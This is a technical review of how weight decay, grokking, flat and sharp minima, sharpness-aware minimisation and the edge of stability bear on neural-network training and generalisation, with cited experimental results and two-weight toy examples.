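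D'Angelo and colleagues' explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower this loss further by scaling up its outputs. Without weight decay, the weights grow and the loss approaches zero. The gradients on individual images then vanish, and so does the noise from estimating the gradient on small batches. Weight decay stops the growth, so with a large learning rate the loss settles above zero and the noise continues. They conjecture that this noise acts as an extra penalty on the network's Jacobian, which measures how strongly its outputs respond to small changes in the weights.

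Their measurements support part of this. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, pairs of α and λ with the same product gave similar test errors, and the best product was about 0.005. As the product rose above that value, the Jacobian norm kept falling but the test error rose, so a smaller Jacobian norm isn't always better. The extra penalty remains a conjecture, and they used several approximations to derive it.

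### Language models that read each text once

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model usually reads most of its text about once, so it has little chance to memorise it. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights in this way and found almost no gap between training and test loss, even without weight decay. But the final training loss was lower with a decay of 0.1 or 0.3 than with none. Penalising large weights cannot lower the minimum of the training loss, so decay must have helped the optimiser get closer to that minimum.

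They also trained a model without decay on a learning-rate schedule chosen to match α/‖w‖ in the decayed run throughout training, and the whole loss curve matched too. This worked only with 32-bit numbers. The matched runs diverged in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is standard for large models and stores 7 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23. In a separate experiment with longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, bfloat16 training diverged for all three random seeds without decay but stayed stable with it. Adjusting the learning rate therefore doesn't replace decay in low-precision training.

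Weight decay helps in some one-pass experiments and hurts in others, and the size of the effect also varies. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models with a billion weights, trained on 96 billion tokens, converged faster without decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found the lowest loss at decay values between 0.5 and 1.0 for models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights, well above the usual 0.1. Those models were trained on 20 tokens per weight, and the best value was lower for longer training. This variation is to be expected if decay mainly sets the effective learning rate, since the best learning rate also depends on the model and the length of the run.

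### Language models that reread the same text

Text may become scarcer than computing power, and developers would then train on the same text many times. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by limiting the training text to 200 million tokens, and tuned the learning rate, number of passes and weight decay together for each of four model sizes.

| Weights | Best decay | Passes through the text |
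|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The best decay was thus 8 to 32 times the usual 0.1. Under the standard recipe, the model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million, and the best loss on held-out text was 3.75. With tuned decay, larger models were consistently better, and extrapolating the fitted trend to unlimited model size gives a loss of 3.43. A loss of 3.75 is equivalent to choosing between about 43 equally likely next tokens, and 3.43 to choosing between about 31. The standard recipe would have needed about 2.1 times as much text to match the 1.4-billion-weight model that was actually trained with tuned decay.

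*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compared decay values of 0.1 and 1.0 with all other settings equal. When models trained on the data only once, the stronger decay gave a worse loss at every compute budget. When they trained on repeated text, it reduced the fitted coefficient for overfitting by about 70%. A penalty on the function would behave this way, lowering accuracy somewhat when there is little to memorise and improving it when there is a lot.

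Other forms of regularisation can partly substitute for weight decay. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared ordinary language models, which predict the next token, with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens. When both had 257 million weights and were trained on 100 million tokens of repeated text with a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. Much stronger decay improved both models and brought their losses close together, so the ordinary model had done worse mostly because it lacked regularisation.

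These results weaken but don't refute D'Angelo and colleagues' general claim that decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate in the standard recipe too, so raising or lowering it would not have produced the same gain. A schedule that matched the strong-decay run's effective learning rate throughout training might still produce that gain. If a run with that schedule overfitted as badly as the standard recipe, that would be good evidence that strong decay restricts the function directly.

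### Grokking

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising from them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic tables, such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it can learn any structure only from the equations. In the best-known run, the training data were half of the 9,312 possible equations. The network fitted them almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million to reach the same accuracy on the other half.

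The early and later solutions both fit the training data, so some inductive bias must favour the later one. Weight decay is an obvious candidate. When Power and colleagues trained networks on a related task, composing permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the training data needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that weak decay can produce such a delay. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in the limit where λ goes to zero. At first the weights follow nearly the same path as they would without decay, until they reach a connected set of solutions where the gradient of the loss is zero. After that, only decay can move them along the set. If decay pulls them off it, the loss pushes them back, so they slide along the set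 in whichever direction reduces their norm fastest. Their speed is proportional to λ, so this phase takes time of order 1/λ.

A model with two weights can show both phases. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has input (1, 1) and target 2, so every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits. Starting from (4, 0), gradient descent changes both weights equally and stops at (3, −1). Weak decay then moves them slowly along the line of fitting solutions to about (1, 1), and the squared norm falls from 10 to 2. The output on the training example stays at 2, but the output on a new input (1, 0) changes from 3 to 1. The network has grokked if the true rule is to add the inputs, but decay has made it worse if the true rule is 3x₁ − x₂, which the weights matched exactly before decay moved them.

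The theorem therefore explains the delay but, as Boursier and colleagues acknowledge, does not guarantee an improvement, which requires the low-norm solution to suit the task. The low-norm solution did suit the task in one of their experiments, which trained a model to fill in the hidden half of a 20 × 20 matrix built from three independent patterns. The model's estimate was a product of two matrices, and decay on such factors favours products with few patterns. The model fitted the visible entries early using many patterns. Much later, all but three patterns faded and the model recovered the hidden entries. The proof also assumes that the weights stay bounded without decay. This excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, because their weights grow forever under cross-entropy loss.

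### Does grokking need a small norm?

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, argued that grokking happens because networks can fit the training data at moderate or large weight norms but generalise only at moderate ones. A network that starts with large weights fits the data first and generalises only after weight decay has reduced its norm. They used this idea to induce grokking on images, text and molecules. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width grokked at similar norms, though at very different times.

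But a network can generalise without having the particular norm that correlates with grokking. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) rescaled a network's weights after every step to hold their norm at a chosen value. On modular addition, the network grokked at every value they tested between 85% and 115% of the usual norm. Holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time it took to grok, so in this setting the norm determines when the network generalises rather than whether it does. Layer normalisation altered the effect, as one would expect if the norm matters only where it affects the function the network computes.

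Grokking without decay is also common. The million-step run was an example, since Power and colleagues state in an appendix that they turned decay off for it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) found grokking on modular arithmetic without decay while the weight norm rose continuously. However, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that a one-layer transformer trained without decay never grokked.

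Rounding errors may explain some of these failures. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes networks whose outputs grew so large that the computed loss rounded to zero on every training example, which stopped learning. Weight decay kept the weights smaller and allowed learning to continue. The paper also found that networks that grokked modular addition without decay had a periodic structure similar to that of networks trained with it, so this structure does not depend on decay.

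The type of loss also matters. Cross-entropy still produces small gradients after a classifier has fitted its data, and these can slowly change the function. In regression, the gradient is zero at a perfect fit, and Boursier and colleagues know of no case of grokking in this setting without explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

The penalty does not have to be on squared weights either. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) produced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank solutions. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) analysed linear regression in which only some inputs matter. As the model approaches a perfect fit, its error on new data falls more sharply if the penalty favours sparse solutions and if the true rule is sparse. The paper also constructed a family of penalties under which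 every solution fits the training data exactly, but a small change in the penalty takes the model from recovering the true rule to doing no better than predicting zero everywhere. A solution that fits the data with a small norm therefore generalises only if the norm matches the structure of the task.

### What the Gaussian prior predicts

Under a Gaussian prior, grokking with weak decay should end at a low-norm solution. All solutions that fit a regression problem exactly have the same likelihood, so the MAP estimate is the one with the highest prior density, which is the one with the smallest norm. A posterior distribution does not describe how long an optimiser takes to find its peak, so Boursier and colleagues had to analyse the training path to explain the delay before the network generalises.

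In experiments on grokking, Power and colleagues found that weight decay towards the network's random initial weights worked nearly as well as decay towards zero. Decay towards the initial weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on those weights, which need not favour a small norm. Power and colleagues concluded that a prior favouring weights near zero explains only part of the benefit of decay.

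For language models, the prior correctly predicts that scarce text calls for more decay. With a fixed prior width, λ = 1/(Nσ²) means that a tenth as much distinct data needs ten times as much decay. The prior does not predict that the best decay quadruples as a model grows from 150 to 600 million weights on the same text, although one could choose a narrower prior for larger models. Kim and colleagues also found that when they averaged the outputs of many models, the best decay for each model was about half the best decay for a model used alone. The prior does not explain this result, because a belief about plausible weights should not depend on how many models will be averaged.

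The prior does not predict that decay helps in normalised layers or lowers training loss in one-pass language models. It also does not explain why test error in image networks depends on the product of decay and learning rate, because the learning rate does not appear in the posterior. In standard image classifiers and one-pass language models, these optimisation effects account for most of the measured benefit of decay. The evidence that decay restricts the function a network learns is stronger for small data sets and repeated text.

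## Do networks in broad basins generalise better?

A trained network is at a flat minimum, in a broad basin, if small changes to its weights barely raise its training loss, and at a sharp minimum if they raise it a lot. Many researchers have argued that networks at flat minima generalise better, and in many experiments the flatter networks had lower test error. But sharpness has several definitions, and under most of them a network's sharpness can change while the function it computes stays the same.

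### Measures of sharpness

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. One common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. Another is the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures along all these directions.

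A third approach measures how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ to every weight raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian on average. The worst possible change of length ρ raises it by about ½ρ² times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Experimenters often measure these rises directly, using changes too large for these approximations to be accurate.

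These measures can rank basins differently. Suppose one network has a million eigenvalues of 0.001, and another has a single eigenvalue of 100 with the rest zero. The first has the larger trace, 1,000 against 100, but the second's largest eigenvalue is 100,000 times as big.

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that, for an interpolating network trained on squared error, the trace equals twice the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken over the training examples. So a network is flat in this sense if small changes in the weights hardly affect its outputs on the training examples, however much they affect its outputs on other inputs.

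### The description-length argument

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that flat minima are simple because their weights can be specified with fewer digits. If the loss may rise by ε, a weight with curvature h can move by √(2ε/h) in either direction. Dividing the curvature by 100 makes this range ten times as wide, so each weight needs one fewer decimal digit, which saves about 3.3 bits per weight, or 3.3 million bits over a million weights.

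The Occam bound explains why a shorter description might help. If each function's prior probability halves with every extra bit of its description, functions with short descriptions get tighter guarantees. But the number of bits depends on how the code represents the weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flatness alone does not ensure a short description. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that they wanted a minimum to be equally flat for each weight.

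*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) describes another common intuition, that the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss surface. On this view, a small shift raises the loss less in a broad basin than in a sharp one. This assumes that new data shift the surface about as far in both kinds of basin, which need not be true.

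### Large and small batches

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived interest in flatness. Engineers knew that networks often did worse on test data when each training step used a large batch of examples. Keskar's team trained six networks five times at each of two batch sizes, 256 examples and a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they let every weight w move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1) and searched for the largest rise in the loss. The table gives that rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

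| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch (%) | Test accuracy, large batch (%) | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.68 | 925.32 |
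| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Every large-batch network ended up in a sharper basin and was less accurate than its small-batch counterpart. Around the large-batch solutions, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole, and was fairly flat in most other directions. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp basins.

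The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, whereas the shallow CIFAR-100 network became only nine times as sharp but lost three points. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Data augmentation and adversarial training narrowed the accuracy gap but left the large-batch minima relatively sharp.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, then showed that large batches need not hurt generalisation. With the same number of passes through the data, a batch size of 4,096 gives only one thirty-second as many steps as a batch size of 128. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet44 scored 92.83% with the small batch and 86.10% with the large one. Increasing the learning rate by a factor of √32 raised the large-batch score to 89.30%, and also computing the batch-normalisation statistics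 on groups of 128 images raised it to 90.50%. When they also trained for as many steps as in the small-batch run, it reached 93.07%. The large batch scored higher in five of six such comparisons and 0.13 points lower in the other.

This also casts doubt on the stopping rule in the earlier experiments. Hoffer and colleagues found that continuing to train at a high learning rate improved the final accuracy even after the validation error had levelled off. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that, on ImageNet, careful tuning of the learning rate was enough to train with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy.

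The batch-size experiments do not isolate the effect of flatness, because a larger batch also changes the noise and the number of steps. The retuned runs do not refute the claim that flat minima generalise better. Hoffer's team assumed that flat minima matter and suggested that weights must travel further to reach them. In their runs, the weights' distance from the starting point grew only logarithmically with the number of steps.

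### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic problem. Most of the networks in this debate use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 changes the curvature of the loss without changing the network's function.

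Two positive weights are enough to show this. Let a network multiply its input by a, pass the result through a ReLU unit and multiply by b. With one training example, whose input and target are both 1, the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The second derivative is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b. The mixed derivative is 2ab − 1, which is 1 wherever ab = 1. At any minimum, the trace is a² + b² and the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace. The trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Both settings compute the same function, so they generalise equally well, but the second is about 50 times as sharp. Adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.005 at the first setting and to 0.5 at the second.

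Dinh and colleagues proved that, at any minimum of a ReLU network where the Hessian is not zero, rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and therefore its trace, arbitrarily large. In deep networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. Volume fails as a measure of flatness for a different reason. The valley along ab = 1 is infinitely long, and the region where the loss stays below a given level has infinite area, so every minimum counts as equally flat. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar failure for a second measure from Keskar's team, which perturbs the weights only within a random subspace.

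The objection refutes the claim that a network must be in a flat basin to generalise well. But it leaves open whether training ever reaches such lopsided weight settings, and whether a better measure of flatness would avoid the problem.

### Adjusting for the scale of the weights

The description-length argument suggests fixing the rescaling problem by measuring the tolerated error in each weight relative to the weight's size. In the two-weight example, changing either weight by 1% changes ab by 1%, both at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1). Each weight therefore needs the same number of significant digits at both settings. The rescaling changes only the absolute size of the tolerated error.

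In 2021, Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when we perturb each weight in proportion to its size. With random perturbations of relative size ρ, the loss rises by about ½ρ² Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the second derivative for weight wᵢ. In the example, the sum is a²b² + b²a² = 2 at every minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that multiplying individual weights by constants doesn't change adaptive sharpness if the function stays the same. This covers the rescalings that normalisation layers permit and the main ones in transformers.

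Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. If the classifier fits all its training data, scaling up its outputs lowers both its adaptive sharpness and its cross-entropy loss, so a more confident network looks flatter even though its predicted classes are the same. Dividing the outputs by their standard deviation before computing the loss fixes this. Adaptive sharpness also isn't constant under the more general changes of coordinates that Dinh's team considered, which can stretch one part of weight space and squeeze another.

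### Correlations across many networks

Even a measure that rescaling doesn't change might not predict generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The networks differed in batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, weight decay, width and optimiser.

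Jiang's team scored each measure with Kendall's rank coefficient. This is the share of network pairs in which the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. To reduce the influence of common causes, the team also computed the coefficient among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results. A measure that tracked only a network's depth and was otherwise random would have scored 0.362 on the plain coefficient but 0.11 on the average.

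Jiang and colleagues found that sharpness measures correlated best with generalisation overall, while many measures based on weight norms correlated negatively with it. They called the sharpness measures promising candidates but did not claim to have shown that flatness causes generalisation.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected that a measure can do well on average and still fail in some conditions. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), they ran 1,600,000 ranking evaluations on 24 measures derived from Jiang's and looked at the worst conditions as well as the typical ones. They concluded that "no measure is robust." Some measures ranked networks well in 90% of conditions, but only on SVHN.

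Both studies used small images and convolutional networks. Andriushchenko's team studied transformers using adaptive sharpness, which avoids the rescaling objection, and compared only networks with the same architecture and training set. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, with or without normalised outputs. The team also studied transformers fine-tuned on image and language tasks. Overall, sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate better than it tracked generalisation. In several cases, sharper networks consistently made fewer errors on data from a different source than the training set.

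*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports another exception. A network trained on a large dataset also fits a small part of it, so its sharpness can be measured on the loss for that part alone. The paper found that such minima are sharp on this smaller dataset's loss, yet generalise better than any of the flat minima in its experiments. Adding training data is one of the most reliable ways to lower test error, so this is a difficult case for flatness as a general explanation. Researchers are still looking for a better measure, and *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes one.

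### Training for flatness

Correlations cannot show whether making a network flatter improves its generalisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to make the network flatter during training. At each step it computes the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w and moves a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖, which approximates the point with the highest loss within that distance. It then uses the gradient at that point to update the original w, so each step needs two gradient computations instead of one.

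In the two-weight example, the largest rise in loss within distance ρ of a minimum is about ½ρ²(a² + b²). Minimising this rise pulls the weights along the valley to (1, 1), exactly as weight decay with λ = ρ² would. The function is the same all along the valley, so in this example the extra flatness doesn't improve predictions on new data.

SAM often helps real networks generalise. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet-18 networks with and without it, using the same ten sets of initial weights and the same order of data. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised the average test accuracy from 72.0% to 79.4%. With data augmentation, the gain was smaller, from 88.6% to 90.8%. On CIFAR-100 without augmentation, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 55.6%. The team kept the training settings simple and did not tune them for the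 best accuracy.

But SAM could improve a network for some reason other than flatness. Wen's team tested this on a task where they could calculate the lowest possible sharpness. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples, using SAM with a batch size of one, and measured sharpness by the Hessian trace.

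| Network | Do all the flattest interpolating networks generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

(The proof for batch normalisation requires a specially structured training set, though SAM generalised without one.)

A bias is a constant added to a unit's input, and on this task it makes pure memorisation possible. Wen and colleagues construct a network with one hidden unit per training example, and set each bias so that the unit responds only to its own example. The network outputs zero on every other input, so it is right on 100 of the roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs. Another network, with four active units, computes the true rule. Both have a trace of 4√31, about 22.3, the lowest value any interpolating network with biases can have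 on this task. The trace can't be used to distinguish them because it depends only on how the outputs behave at the training inputs.

In networks with biases, SAM found a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but SAM generalised much worse, and its accuracy began to fall after 4,000 passes through the data. In networks with layer normalisation, SAM generalised almost perfectly, even though some of the flattest possible solutions only memorise the data. The memorising and generalising solutions are equally flat, so something else about SAM must have favoured the generalising ones. The networks are small and the task is artificial, but the results show that finding flat minima isn't SAM's only effect.

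### Regularised networks can be sharper

Mason-Williams's team also measured the sharpness of their trained networks, using two measures that the layer rescalings of Dinh's team do not affect. The Fisher–Rao norm reflects how strongly the loss responds when all the weights grow together. Relative flatness combines the curvature in the last layer with the size of that layer's weights and, despite its name, is higher for sharper networks. The table shows averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

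| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0 | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 0.127 | 88.8 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 3.940 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 5.571 | 4,971 |

The least accurate networks were the flattest, and even SAM made networks sharper. On TinyImageNet, however, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while lowering the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427. Greater sharpness also did not always improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, increasing SAM's radius ρ from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the norm from 8.7 to 14.8 but cut accuracy from 83.5% to 62.9%.

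Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how intricate the learned function is. To test this, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points. As they moved the rings closer together, the networks became sharper because the task required a tighter boundary, but every network still classified all the test points correctly.

Differences in confidence may explain part of the CIFAR-10 result. The baseline networks fitted every training image with a loss of about 0.0001, and cross-entropy makes such confident networks look flat. The reported gaps imply training accuracies of about 99.0% with augmentation and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM, so those networks still had some training loss. Neither measure in the table normalises the outputs to correct for this.

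The two measures also give opposite results for a network that memorised its labels. The team trained the baseline network on completely random labels, then measured its sharpness on the correctly labelled training images. Its Fisher–Rao norm was 283, far above every value in the table, so by that measure it is much sharper than the most accurate network. Its relative flatness was only 47, about a hundredth of the most accurate network's value, which would make it much flatter.

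### Theorems linking flatness to generalisation

Rescaling can sharpen any minimum without limit, but can flatten it only so far. In the two-weight example, a² + b² is at least 2 whenever ab = 1. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) builds on this asymmetry, studying two-layer networks without biases on regression tasks in which the target depends on only a few directions of the input. The inputs are Gaussian, the number of training examples n equals the number of input dimensions, and the network has at least n hidden units.

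Their first theorem concerns interpolating networks that predict badly because their hidden units point away from the relevant directions. For ReLU units, the trace of such a network is at least about √n times the minimum over all interpolating networks, even after the best rescaling. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of roughly 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second theorem covers targets that are sums of functions that each depend on one direction. If the labels contain little noise and the network can represent the target closely, every interpolating network whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises.

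Vardhan and colleagues argue that Wen's memorising network does not undermine this result, because that network relies on inputs at the corners of a cube. But a similar network seems possible with their Gaussian inputs. With n random inputs in n dimensions, one can almost always find weights that give a hidden unit a positive total on one chosen training example and negative totals on all the others. A network with one such ReLU unit per example can memorise the training set without biases, and rescaling each unit brings the trace down to the minimum. Making the negative totals more negative leaves the trace unchanged but requires larger weights, so the network's errors on new inputs can grow without limit. The second theorem therefore appears to need a further condition that excludes such networks. Wen's proof for networks without biases requires more training examples than input dimensions,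 which makes it harder for a unit to single out one example.

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a different measure for networks trained with weight decay. Let hᵢ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian and λ the decay coefficient. Their soft rank is

Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ).

The soft rank roughly counts the directions in which the loss is more curved than the penalty. An eigenvalue 100 times as large as λ adds 0.99 to the count, and one a hundredth as large as λ adds 0.01. Increasing the curvature in an already steep direction therefore barely changes the soft rank. With λ = 0.0005, it is within 0.001 of 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the traces differ by a factor of 50.

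Under certain conditions, the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data equals the soft rank of the Hessian over the whole data distribution, divided by the number of training examples. A soft rank of 1,000 with 50,000 examples would mean a gap of 0.02. The result holds in the limit of many examples, and requires that the network's errors and confidence be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs and that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

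Heavily overparameterised networks often fail the last condition because they are too confident on new data. The generalisation gap then depends on a second factor, which compares the network's actual errors with its predicted uncertainty. Shoham and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate this factor from the training data of an overfitted network, because the network makes almost no errors on that data. For interpolating networks, then, even a sound measure of flatness accounts for only part of the gap.

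## What makes gradient descent settle in broad basins?

The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. Below that limit, finite steps and gradient noise can each move the weights slowly towards flatter solutions, even though an ordinary training loss includes no penalty for sharpness.

### The ceiling set by the learning rate

Suppose the loss along one direction is ½hx², with curvature h and its minimum at x = 0. The gradient is hx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

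x ← (1 − ηh)x.

If h is above 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so x jumps across the minimum and lands further away each time. Gradient descent with η = 0.01 therefore can't settle at a minimum with curvature above 200 in any direction. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the largest curvature at a minimum is a² + b². The minimum at (10, 0.1) is unstable for learning rates above about 0.02, while the one at (1, 1) is stable for any learning rate below 1.

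Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that sharpness usually rises to this ceiling during training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient on the whole training set, and measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In one run, a small fully connected network learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. Its sharpness rose until it reached the ceiling, which was 200 for this learning rate. The weights then swung back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, and the loss spiked after about 215 steps. But training did not diverge. The loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and they also found it in convolutional networks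 and a transformer.

In these experiments, gradient descent tended to move towards sharper regions until the learning rate stopped it. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness immediately rose again until it reached the new ceiling. They also trained a VGG image network with a close approximation to infinitely small steps, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Training this network at a learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16, where the ceiling is 12.5.

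Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness in this sense is connected to generalisation. Sharpness can also end up low for reasons other than the ceiling, since under cross-entropy loss it usually drops late in training as the predictions become more confident. With small batches, sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, though higher learning rates still lead to flatter regions.

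### Why the oscillations do not diverge

On an exact quadratic the swings would grow forever. In a real network the curvature changes from place to place, which turns out to limit them. Let x be the weights' displacement from the middle of a valley along the steepest direction, and let S be the sharpness. The ordinary pull back towards the middle is proportional to x and averages out over the swings. The effect of the changing curvature is proportional to x², so it does not average out, and the average gradient is about

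∇L + ½E[x²]∇S,

where E[x²] is the average squared displacement. The swings therefore push the weights towards lower sharpness, and they push harder as they grow. Once S falls below 2/η, the swings shrink again.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) use this mechanism, which they credit to a 2023 paper by Damian and others, to predict the smoothed path of training. Sharpness tends to rise, and only one size of swing exactly offsets this tendency. Inserting that size into the formula gives an equation they call the central flow. When a single direction is unstable, the flow follows the loss gradient minus the part that would change the sharpness. The derivation is informal, but the equation closely predicted long training runs of several practical networks. It covers only full-batch training and does not explain why sharpness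 tends to rise.

Most rigorous results concern simpler functions. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function that shows the same behaviour and proved why training on it ends with sharpness just below 2/η. Theorists are still working on the problem, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

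### The penalty hidden in finite steps

Even below the ceiling, finite steps change where training ends. With infinitely small steps, the weights would follow the gradient flow dw/dt = −∇L. The gradient changes as they move, so after a time η they would have moved by

−η∇L + ½η²H∇L + terms of order η³.

A single step of gradient descent moves them by −η∇L, because it uses the gradient at the starting point throughout. It therefore differs from the flow by about −½η²H∇L. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², an extra term in the loss would produce the same difference. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, conclude that gradient descent stays closer to the gradient flow of the modified loss

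L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The error per step is then of order η³, compared with η² for the flow of the original loss.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it cannot help the weights escape from a minimum. It can only influence which of many connected minima they reach. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a two-weight model like the one above, in which each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r², where r = ab − 1 is the error on the training example. The closer a² is to b² at a minimum, the flatter the minimum. Infinitely small steps leave a² − b² unchanged, so a run starting from (3, 0) ends at a minimum with sharpness 9.2. With η = 0.2, it ends at one with sharpness 8.4. Both values are below the ceiling of 10, so the ceiling does not explain the difference.

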